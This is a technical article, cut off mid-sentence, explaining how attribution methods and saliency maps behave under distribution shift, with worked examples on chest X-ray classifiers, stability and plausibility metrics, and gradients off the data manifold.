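# How saliency maps and attribution scores degrade under distribution shift

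## Attribution methods and distribution shift

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input, such as a pixel, an image region or a table column, contributed to a model's output. A saliency map shows these scores for an image as a heat map. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the inputs it later receives. It happens all the time once a model is in use, for example when a hospital buys new scanners or customers change their habits, and people keep reading the attributions afterwards.

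In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested it on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, was 0.802 on the Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.717 on the NIH ones. A saliency method would still produce a map for every NIH prediction. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines an attribution method as a function of the model, the input and the output. The function does not take the training data as an argument, so it returns a map for any image of the right size, whether or not the network was trained on anything like it.

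Commercial tools behave the same way. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a product trained on 262,445 X-rays of adults, on 958 children. (The vendor is among the authors' affiliations.) The tool gives each finding a score from 0 to 100 and a map of its location. It did well overall, with an AUC of 0.94, but less well in children under seven (0.91) than in older ones (0.96). In a ten-year-old with a history of bone cancer in a rib, the map marked the right area, with a score of 73%, but the tool labelled it consolidation, fibrosis and nodule because it has no label for a bone tumour. In the radiography experiment *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants saw a map beside each score so that they could judge whether the output rested on the appropriate part of the image. The rib case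 passes that check even though its labels are wrong.

The Allen School (2021) at the University of Washington described COVID-19 detectors that its researchers had trained on chest X-rays, copying the data collection of published systems. Accuracy fell by half on X-rays from outside sources. The saliency maps highlighted image corners, the diaphragm and the markers that show the patient's left or right side. These maps may well have been faithful, meaning that they matched what actually drove the network's output, even though a radiologist would call them bad. The researchers suspected that the positive and negative cases came from different datasets, in which case a network could score well just by recognising the dataset. A strange map under shift may therefore be an error in the map or an accurate picture of strange behaviour in the model.

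### Six attribution methods

The model's score for class $c$ on an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_N$ is $S_c(x)$, and the attribution of feature $i$ is $A_i$.

**Gradient map.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored each pixel by the size of the gradient, the rate at which the class score would change if the pixel changed slightly:

$$A_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

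The method needs a differentiable model and one forward and one backward pass. Its known weakness is saturation. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) gives a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises until $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit even though the output depends on nothing else.

**Gradient times input.** Here the gradient keeps its sign, and the value of the feature multiplies it:

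$$A_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input needs the same access to the model as the gradient map. In a linear model, it equals the term each feature adds to the sum. It does not fix saturation. In the example above, the input is two and the gradient is zero, so the attribution is still zero.

**Integrated Gradients.** This method compares the input with a reference input $\bar{x}$, often a black image, and averages the gradients along the straight line between them:

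$$A_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients requires gradients at many points on the straight line from a reference input $\bar{x}$ to the input $x$, and the user has to choose the reference. With $\bar{x} = 0$, the method gives the correct attribution for the saturated example at $x = 2$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$. In general, the attributions add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x})$, the difference in class score between the input and the reference.

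**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju and colleagues introduced this method in 2017 for convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids (feature maps), each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Let $F^k_{uv}$ be the value of grid $k$ at position $(u, v)$, and $Z$ the number of positions. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part:

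$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F^k_{uv}}, \qquad M_{uv} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k F^k_{uv}\Big)$$

Grad-CAM needs access to one layer inside the network, and the map it produces is coarse. The network that Zech and colleagues used shrinks a 224 by 224 pixel X-ray to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide. The smooth blobs in a published Grad-CAM picture come from stretching the grid back over the image.

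**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed LIME in 2016. For an image, it divides the picture into regions, makes many variants with random regions blanked out, runs the model on all of them and fits a simple model $g$, usually linear, to the results:

$$\min_{g} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \, \big(S_c(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is a variant, $z'$ lists which regions are on or off in $z$, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to variants close to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. LIME needs only the model's outputs on the variants, not its gradients.

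**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee based SHAP (2017) on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players according to what each adds to every possible team. The players are now features. Let $v(T)$ be the model's average output when the features in the set $T$ keep their values from $x$ and the others take values from a sample of background data. Then

$$A_i = \sum_{T \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|! \, (N - |T| - 1)!}{N!} \, \big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

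SHAP needs the model's outputs on mixtures that take some features from the input $x$ and the rest from the background data. Twenty features have about a million subsets, so for most models the software approximates the sum over subsets. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on $x$ and its average output on the background data.

The gradient map, gradient times input and Grad-CAM run the model only on $x$. Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP also run it on modified inputs, such as dimmed copies of an X-ray, photographs with parts masked out, or a loan application that combines one person's age with another's income. SmoothGrad, a common variant of the gradient map that averages it over noisy copies of $x$, does too. The training distribution may contain nothing like these modified inputs, even when $x$ itself is ordinary. Methods that use them can therefore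 introduce distribution shift themselves, in addition to any shift in $x$.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let $X$ be the input and $Y$ its correct label. Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Zech and colleagues found an example within Mount Sinai, where the inpatient wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive held the emergency X-rays in inverted colours, with air showing white. Inverting an X-ray does not change the patient's condition, so the correct label stays the same, but a network could tell the two departments apart on all 6,254 test images.

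Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$, usually with the assumption that each class looks the same as before. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from the NIH. Suppose some shadow on the lung is ten times as common with pneumonia as without it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has an 84% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and an 11% chance at the NIH. Label shift therefore changes $P(Y \mid X)$ too, so it is not as distinct from concept drift as the notation suggests.

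Networks also learn to exploit differences in disease rates between hospitals. Zech and colleagues built training sets in which 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients had pneumonia. The resulting network reached an AUC of 0.899 on new patients from those two hospitals, but 0.641 on patients from a third hospital, in Indiana. When the two training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the AUCs were 0.739 and 0.732, which is strong evidence that the first network was using the hospital as a clue. The team also trained a separate network to identify the hospital and mapped which parts of the image it used. The side markers stood out, but on average 36 of the 49 grid cells were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty, so the clue would be spread across most of a heat map.

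Concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ itself: the same input now has a different correct label. The labelling of the two hospitals' X-rays comes close to this. A program read the Mount Sinai radiologists' reports and marked an X-ray positive if the radiologist had raised pneumonia as a possibility, while the NIH labels followed a stricter rule. One and the same X-ray could count as pneumonia in New York and as normal at the NIH. (This also means that part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% comes from the labelling and not from the patients.)

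With enough labelled data, one can try to test which kind of shift has occurred. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) ordered a public set of payment transactions by time and compared the earliest 60% with four later windows. In each window, between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution, so there was covariate shift. The fraud rate fell from 4.32% in the first window to 3.13% in the third, a moderate label shift. To look for concept drift, Ozechi trained a classifier to tell old transactions from new ones and checked whether it improved when also given the fraud labels. It did not, and a fraud detector trained on the early period lost no significant accuracy later. This is decent evidence against a large concept drift, but the test could easily miss a small one, since only about one transaction in 25 is fraudulent and the labels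 therefore give the classifier little information.

Hospitals rarely differ in just one of these ways. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested an unmodified product at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. They list differences in patient mix, disease prevalence, beam direction, use of portable or fixed machines, detector hardware, image processing and local reporting habits. These differences include all three kinds of shift, and you cannot tell from a drop in accuracy at a new site which kind caused it.

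### Three kinds of out-of-distribution image set

Studies of image classifiers usually sort their test sets by where the images came from, not by which probability has changed. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) give the taxonomy most relevant here. They object that "out-of-distribution" commonly covers any difference between two distributions, so people may believe they have made general progress on such data when the progress holds only in limited cases. They separate four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. The first three recur in work on attributions. A transformed set consists of the original images after a definite operation, such as noise, blur or rotation. A related set has similar subjects from another source. A complement set contains what the training data left out, typically entire classes.

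Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, built one set of each kind for two collections of photographs, CUB (200 species of birds) and COCO (everyday scenes and objects):

| Kind of set | Counterpart to CUB | Counterpart to COCO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformed | CUB images with added noise and geometric changes | COCO images with random blurs, rotations and other changes |
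| Related | NABirds, 555 species of North American birds | CIFAR-100, small pictures in 100 classes |
| Complementary | 50 non-animal classes from CIFAR-100 | iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal species |

The categories overlap slightly. NABirds counts as related, but it has 555 species and CUB has 200, so a classifier trained on CUB has no correct answer available for most of them. CIFAR-100 is in both columns, under different headings. Whether a correct answer exists matters a good deal for attributions. Blurring a photo of a sparrow doesn't change its correct label, so it is reasonable to ask whether the map still marks the features that identify the bird. A bird classifier given a picture of a sweet pepper can only output a bird species, so any map of that prediction explains a mistake.

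## What makes an explanation worse: faithfulness, stability and plausibility

A saliency map of a mistaken prediction can be good or bad, depending on what it is compared with. Let $E(f, x)$ be the attributions that a method $E$ produces for a model $f$ and an input $x$. Comparing them with the model tests faithfulness, comparing them with the attributions for another input tests stability, and comparing them with an expert's opinion tests plausibility.

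An explanation $E(f, x)$ is faithful if the features it scores highly are the ones that drive $f(x)$. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. It has no generally accepted formula, because for most networks nobody knows the reasoning process independently of the explanation. Researchers usually estimate it by removing the highest-ranked features and recording how the output changes.

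Stability is agreement between the explanations $E(f, x)$ and $E(f, x')$, where $x'$ is a changed version of $x$, such as the same X-ray with more noise. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, calls this consistency.

Plausibility is agreement between $E(f, x)$ and the region $H(x)$ that an expert would mark as relevant, without checking the explanation against the model's behavior.

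### Each property without the others

Suppose an X-ray classifier recognises pneumonia by the watermark of a hospital that treats many severe cases. A saliency map that marks the watermark is faithful, but no radiologist would find it plausible. Radiologists would find a map that outlines the lungs plausible, even though it misrepresents what the classifier relies on.

A saliency map that is the same for every image is perfectly stable but useless. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method. The constant method scored a perfect 1 for stability over time, but the features it ranked highest had no predictive value (an $R^2$ of about zero). Gradient times input scored only 0.21 for stability but had an $R^2$ of 0.87.

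A map can also be faithful without being stable. Let $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the brightness of the two upper corners of an X-ray. At $(0.51, 0.50)$ the gradient is $(1, 0)$, and at $(0.50, 0.51)$ it is $(0, 1)$, though the output is 0.51 at both points. A change too small to see moves the gradient map from one corner to the other, but the map is faithful at both points because the output responds only to the brighter corner. The map is also implausible, since neither corner shows any lung.

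An explanation can be plausible without being stable or faithful. For example, a program could explain a diagnosis of pneumonia in both lungs by marking the left lung if the first pixel's value is even and the right lung if it is odd. The mark is plausible because it always falls inside the region a radiologist would choose. But it is unstable, because changing one pixel can move it to the other lung, and unfaithful, because the program never runs the classifier.

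The result in the corner example depends on the attribution method. SHAP with a black image as background data gives $(0.26, 0.25)$ before the change and $(0.25, 0.26)$ after it, so its map hardly changes. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of changing a corner slightly, while SHAP measures the effect of replacing it altogether. Faithfulness is therefore relative to a particular question about the model, and two faithful methods can differ in stability.

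People often treat plausibility as evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation shows the model's reasoning. They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlighting would help users make better decisions, although it has nothing to do with how the model works.

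Models can also reach right answers in ways that no human would. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a language model on reading-comprehension questions, then deleted the questions, leaving only the passages and the answer options. The model kept its original answer on 64% of items. A faithful attribution for those answers might well give the question little weight, and it would then score poorly against human annotations. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes further and argues that implausible explanations are the useful ones, since they may reveal an implausible mechanism in the model.

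### Four cases under distribution shift

When the inputs shift, a fixed model may keep using the same features or, as the corner example shows, switch to others. The map may or may not change as well.

| | The map stays the same | The map changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The model uses the same features** | Correct | False alarm |
| **The model uses different features** | Missed change | Correct |

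An explanation fails under distribution shift when it no longer shows what the classifier relies on. Suppose a hospital buys a scanner that produces noisier X-rays. If the classifier still relies on the same shadow in the lung but its gradient map turns to speckle, the map gives a false alarm. If the classifier now relies on the side marker but the map still outlines the lungs, the map misses the change. The missed change is probably more dangerous, since a familiar-looking map gives nobody a reason to investigate. A map that moves to the side marker along with the classifier looks implausible but is correct, and it may even serve as a warning that the data have changed.

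(The table only works if the map was faithful before the shift. A map that was wrong and stays wrong in the same way also lands in the top left cell. A map that changes along with the model must also change to the right features.)

"The saliency maps degraded" can therefore mean that they no longer match the model, that they changed, or that they look worse to an expert. Only the first is a loss of faithfulness, so the Allen School's maps highlighting side markers need not count as degraded.

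The difficulty in practice is telling the rows apart, because nobody directly observes which features a large network uses. Daroya, Sun and Maji, in *COSE*, use the prediction as a stand-in. They change images in ordinary ways, such as flips, rotations and contrast adjustments. Where the prediction stays the same, they want the map to stay the same too, and they call the average similarity of the maps consistency ($C$). Where the prediction changes, they want a different map, and the average dissimilarity is sensitivity ($D$). For sensitivity, they also compare maps from the same network at different stages of training. The combined score is the harmonic mean:

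$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2\,C\,D}{C + D}$$

The constant map has $C = 1$ and $D = 0$, so its COSE is zero, which is an improvement on scoring stability alone. Grad-CAM performed best in most experiments. However, Daroya and colleagues also trained their networks on the same kinds of changes, so the results mostly concern variation already present in training.

The bigger problem is that a network can keep its prediction while changing which parts of the input it uses. Ju and colleagues showed this with a film review classifier in which one part selects about 20% of the words and a second part classifies the review as positive or negative from those words alone. They replaced up to 10% of the words in each review with near-synonyms, searching for replacements that changed the selection but not the classification. For 31.8% of the reviews, they found a version whose selected words did not overlap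 with the original selection. This rose to 50.5% when they replaced up to 20% of the words. An attribution method that reported the same words before and after would have been wrong about what the second part used. Because the team searched for the worst replacements, these figures show how often this can happen, not how often ordinary distribution shift causes it.

### Measures of stability

Three measures of agreement between two maps are common. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which the maps rank the $N$ pixels. If pixel $i$ has rank $r_i$ in one map and $r'_i$ in the other, and there are no ties, then

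$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i (r_i - r'_i)^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}$$

It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Top-$k$ overlap looks only at the highest-ranked pixels. If $T$ and $T'$ are the sets of the top $k$ pixels in the two maps, their intersection over union (IoU) is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|T \cap T'|}{|T \cup T'|}$$

Two maps can be expected to have an IoU above zero by chance alone. If each selects 20% of the pixels at random, a given pixel is in both selections with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ and in at least one with probability $0.2 + 0.2 - 0.04 = 0.36$, so the expected IoU is about $0.04 / 0.36 = 0.11$. In general, two random selections of a share $p$ have an expected IoU of about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.43 for selections of 60%. Unrelated real maps tend to agree more than random ones, for instance because photographers put their subject in the middle. The IoU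 between maps of different images is therefore a better baseline where one can compute it.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two maps. With means $\mu$ and $\mu'$, variances $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$, covariance $\sigma_{12}$ and two small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, the score for a window is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + c_1)(2\sigma_{12} + c_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2)}$$

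and the score for the map is the average over windows. In a window where both maps are zero, the score is 1. Two maps that are mostly blank can therefore score well while marking different things.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, computed all three for four attribution methods on original and altered images. The alterations were rotation, translation, brightening, noise and JPEG compression. These are the averages for three of the methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

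| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 100 values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The correlations here are on the usual scale from −1 to 1. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so that unrelated maps score 0.5. LIME's score of 0.58 on that scale is a correlation of only 0.16, which is weak, though they conclude that LIME preserves the ranking of features comparatively well. The overlaps are better than they look, because the top 100 values are only 0.07% of the 150,528 in a map and chance agreement is therefore about 0.0003. The 0.06 of Integrated Gradients is about 180 times that.

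Grad-CAM's lead is probably due in part to its coarse grid, which smooths away small changes, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also suggest.

Rankings of models by stability are fragile too. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared maps of the same chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning three networks, so here the model changed and the inputs did not. They used two relatives of Grad-CAM:

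| Network | LayerCAM: IoU | LayerCAM: correlation | Grad-CAM++: IoU | Grad-CAM++: correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

By IoU, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim about stability must name the attribution method. It seems that it must also name the measure, because under both methods, ranking the networks by correlation exactly reverses the IoU ranking. One possible reason is that, for IoU, they count every pixel above a fixed brightness, so a diffuse map marks a larger area and gets more agreement by chance.

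### Paired inputs and unchanged predictions

All these measures compare two maps of the same thing. Comparing the average map at one hospital with the average map at another would not do. If the second hospital has more patients with pneumonia in the left lung, its average map shifts towards that lung, although neither the network nor the attribution method has changed. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) gives a typical paired measure, for following a model through training. It takes one minus the rank correlation for each input and averages over a fixed set of inputs. For shifted inputs, the same idea gives

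$$D = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big(1 - \rho\big(E(f, x_j),\, E(f, x'_j)\big)\Big)$$

where $x'_j$ is the altered version of $x_j$. Natural shift rarely supplies such pairs, since few patients have an X-ray at both hospitals on the same day. This is why most studies of stability alter images artificially.

The two maps in a pair also need to be aligned before they are compared. If a bird moves 20 pixels to the right, a correct map moves with it. Daroya and colleagues undo each flip or rotation on the map, and Lago and colleagues also turn rotated maps back. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe no such step. They found lower stability under rotation and translation than under changes in brightness and noise (0.50 against 0.56 on their combined score), and some of that gap may come from the object's movement.

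Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare maps only where the top prediction is the same for both images. They argue that an attribution explains a particular prediction. If noise changes the prediction from "flamingo" to "ibis", the first map explains the flamingo score and the second explains the ibis score, so we would expect the maps to differ. Without this filter, a fragile classifier would make every attribution method look unstable.

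But the filter can discard nearly all the pairs. On average, 34.5% passed after noise, 1.0% after JPEG compression and 0.1% after translation. These rates are low partly because the team did not fine-tune its networks. It gave the small CIFAR-10 pictures to ImageNet classifiers, and for COCO it replaced the output layer without training the networks on the new classes. The reported rates are also inconsistent. Averaging the highest rate for each of the five alterations gives 41%, yet the reported average for ImageNet is 63%. The images that pass are the ones the alteration affected least, so a stability score for them may overstate how stable explanations are for the rest.

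One could instead compare the two maps for a fixed class, say flamingo, whatever the top prediction is. This would keep all the pairs and the same question, but neither this method nor the filter would show whether the network still uses the same features. Such tests rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, which is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. The corner example and the film reviews both violate this assumption.

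Lago and colleagues varied the radiation dose and rotation of synthetic mammograms. The similarity of the maps fluctuated noticeably while the lesion detector's accuracy stayed steady, which they take as a sign that the attribution methods behave inconsistently. They may be right, but the detector could also have kept its accuracy by using different features to find the same lesions. Ju and colleagues suggest testing attribution methods on models trained to resist such image changes and leaving out low-confidence predictions. Both steps would make an unnoticed change in the features the model uses less likely, but wouldn't rule it out.

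### ERI-D, a stability score for distributions

Sengupta and colleagues propose a score that needs no pairs, as part of a family they call the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI). Let $\bar{E}_P$ be the average of $E(f, x)$ over inputs from the original distribution $P$, and $\bar{E}_Q$ the average over the shifted distribution $Q$. With a distance $d$ between attributions, the distributional member of the family is

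$$\text{ERI-D} = \frac{1}{1 + d(\bar{E}_P, \bar{E}_Q)}$$

A score of 1 means that the average attribution has not moved at all.

Sengupta and colleagues also derive a lower bound. They assume that the attribution method is Lipschitz, meaning that there is a constant $L$ with $d(E(f, x), E(f, x')) \le L \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$ for all pairs of inputs. They measure the shift by the Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1(P, Q)$, the smallest average distance by which one has to move the inputs to turn $P$ into $Q$. Then

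$$\text{ERI-D} \ge \frac{1}{1 + L \, W_1(P, Q)}$$

With $L = 2$ and $W_1 = 0.1$, for example, the score is at least 0.83.

The proof pairs inputs from $P$ with inputs from $Q$ so that the average distance within a pair is as small as possible. This minimum is $W_1$. The difference between the average attributions under $P$ and $Q$ is the average of the differences within pairs, so its size is at most the average size of those differences. By the Lipschitz assumption, the size of each difference is at most $L$ times the distance between the paired inputs, so the average size is at most $L \, W_1$.

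The proof bounds the distance between averages by the average distance between matches. This step works if $d$ comes from a norm, such as Euclidean distance, but the triangle inequality alone, which is all the proof uses, does not guarantee it for every metric. For example, if $d(u, v) = \sqrt{|u - v|}$ and half the matches differ by 1 and half by 0, the averages are $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ apart, but the average distance is only 0.5.

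The Lipschitz assumption is also strong. In the corner example, the gradient jumps from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ over an arbitrarily small distance, so no finite $L$ exists. Networks built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$, generally have such jumps in their gradients.

Even where the bound holds, it does not show whether the attributions are faithful to what drives the model. It depends only on the size of the shift and on how smoothly the attributions vary with the input. For example, the constant map has $L = 0$ and an ERI-D of 1 for every model and every shift.

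The averages can also hide changes in individual maps. Suppose half the maps are $(1, 0)$ and half are $(0, 1)$, and every map is reversed after the shift. The average is $(0.5, 0.5)$ both times, so ERI-D is 1 although every map changed. Conversely, the extra patients with pneumonia in the left lung would lower ERI-D even if every map were correct. The main experiments of Sengupta and colleagues cover noise, redundant features, time and retraining, and include no ERI-D values.

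### Scoring plausibility against expert masks

To score plausibility, researchers ask an expert to outline the relevant region, or use an existing outline of the object. The pointing game checks whether the highest point of the map falls inside the outline and reports the share of hits:

$$\text{PG} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_i E_i(f, x_j) \in H(x_j)\Big]$$

The pointing game checks only whether the map's highest-scoring point falls inside the object's outline, and ignores the rest of the map. If an outline covers 30% of the image, a random point will fall inside it 30% of the time, so scores for large and small objects are not comparable.

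Overlap measures use more of the map. Some count how many important pixels fall inside the outline, as Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) describe in *EvalAttAI*. Others compute the IoU between the outline and the marked region, which depends on the region's size. If the map marks 20% of the image and a lesion covers 2%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if the map covers the lesion completely. Lago and colleagues avoid this by drawing a box around the map's highest point and comparing it with a box around the lesion. On their synthetic mammograms, where they knew every lesion's exact position, Ablation CAM scored clearly higher than Eigen CAM. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network to see what each contributes, while Eigen CAM summarises the main pattern in the feature maps.

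The right outline to compare a saliency map with depends on the question the map is meant to answer. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish between asking why a network labels an image "dog" and why it labels it "husky". General dog features are relevant to the first question, and the blue eyes or fur pattern are relevant to the second. If maps are scored against an outline of the whole dog, a map of the general features and a map of the husky features count as equally good.

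*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, groups measures of this kind under plausibility, but authors often present them as tests of whether an explanation is correct. Nielsen and colleagues found that networks trained to withstand noise produce maps that are more plausible but not more faithful in general. A higher score after such training is therefore weak evidence that the explanations have improved. A lower score at a new hospital is just as hard to interpret, because the network may have switched to other features, the attribution method may no longer reflect what the network uses, or the lesions there may be smaller and harder for the map to hit.

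## Model behaviour that the training data do not settle

Training adjusts a model until its outputs on the training data are roughly right. It has much less effect on the outputs for inputs unlike anything in the data, but attribution methods depend on those outputs too. A gradient measures how the output changes when one feature changes and the rest do not, and SHAP and LIME run the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur together. Two models that agree on every training example can therefore have very different attributions, even for an ordinary input.

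### A family of models that fit the same data

Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, once as the applicant declares it ($x_1$) and once as the tax office confirms it ($x_2$). The lender subtracts the average, so both columns have mean zero. In the training data the two always match, and the correct output is their shared value. For any number $c$, consider the model

$$f_c(x) = (1 + c)\,x_1 - c\,x_2 = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

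The second term is zero whenever the columns match, so every model in the family is perfect on the training data, and more data of the same kind can't narrow down $c$. But the gradient is $(1+c, -c)$. For $c = 0$ it is $(1, 0)$, so the output doesn't depend on the income the tax office confirmed. For $c = 4$ it is $(5, -4)$, so a higher confirmed income lowers the output.

One can split the gradient into two parts:

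$$(1+c,\; -c) = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right) + \left(c + \tfrac12\right)(1, -1)$$

The first part points along the line $x_1 = x_2$. The data determine it, because the output has to rise at the right rate as the two incomes rise together. The second part points away from the line, and the data do not constrain it.

If the lender trains a linear model by gradient descent on the squared error, the starting weights $(a, b)$ determine $c$. Every training input has the form $(t, t)$, so each step changes both weights by the same amount. Their sum moves to 1, but their difference stays at $a - b$. Since the final difference is $1 + 2c$, we get $c = (a - b - 1)/2$. Starting from $(0, 0)$ gives $c = -\tfrac12$, which averages the two columns, and starting from $(9, 0)$ gives $c = 4$. Starting weights are usually small, so $c = 4$ is larger than this simple model would normally produce. A slight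 penalty on large weights would also push $c$ towards $-\tfrac12$, the value at which $(1+c)^2 + c^2$ is smallest.

Something similar happens in neural networks. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers training inputs that lie in a flat subspace. Training on them changes only the part of each first-layer weight vector inside the subspace, and the rest keeps its random initial value. The paper proves that this tends to leave a large gradient at right angles to the subspace, and that the gradient grows as the data fill fewer dimensions. If the data leave $\ell$ dimensions unused, the guarantee holds with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$. That bound is 6% for one unused dimension and 99.8% for a hundred. Photographs don't lie in a flat subspace, so the theorem only suggests that networks trained on them behave the same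 way.

An input can also be unfamiliar because it lies beyond the range of the data, for example if both incomes are ten times the highest on record. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that a ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and that the outermost pieces extend indefinitely because no data exist past the edge to create further ones. The gradient is constant within a piece, so an applicant far beyond the data can get exactly the same gradient map as one at the edge, with no sign that anything is unusual.

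### Gradients off the data manifold

The data manifold is the set of inputs that the data can occupy. For the lender it is the line $x_1 = x_2$, and for photographs it is probably a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, measure how much of a model's sensitivity lies off this manifold. If $u$ is random noise and $u_{\text{off}}$ is its component at right angles to the manifold, their ratio is

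$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]}$$

They prove that, as the noise becomes very small, $\rho$ equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. For the income models,

$$\rho = \frac{2\left(c + \tfrac12\right)^2}{(1+c)^2 + c^2}$$

which is 0 for $c = -\tfrac12$, 0.5 for $c = 0$ and 0.99 for $c = 4$. In the last case, almost the entire gradient concerns changes that never occur in the data.

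Ordinary image networks seem to have this problem too. Srinivas and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and restore images. With little or no robustness training, the networks responded more strongly to random changes off the manifold than on it. Stronger robustness training at first lowered the off-manifold response and left the on-manifold response about the same. Beyond some point, both responses and accuracy fell.

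This order makes sense because a gradient penalty shrinks both parts of the gradient. Shrinking the on-manifold part makes the network worse at its task, while shrinking the off-manifold part does not hurt performance on the training data. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous proof of this for neural networks. They also found that the gradients most resembled the structure of real images at intermediate penalty strengths, where the networks were accurate and relatively insensitive off the manifold.

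Robustness training changes the map by changing the network. The speckle in an ordinary network's gradient map reflects that network's real sensitivity to its inputs. Removing this sensitivity does not make the network right about unfamiliar inputs. For example, if declared income is one unit above average and confirmed income is average, the model with $c = -\tfrac12$ outputs 0.5. That would be wrong if only declared income mattered, and the training data cannot show whether only declared income matters.

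### A function that the softmax cancels

Classifiers have another freedom, which remains even on the training data. A network usually computes a raw score, or logit, $S_i(x)$ for each class and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

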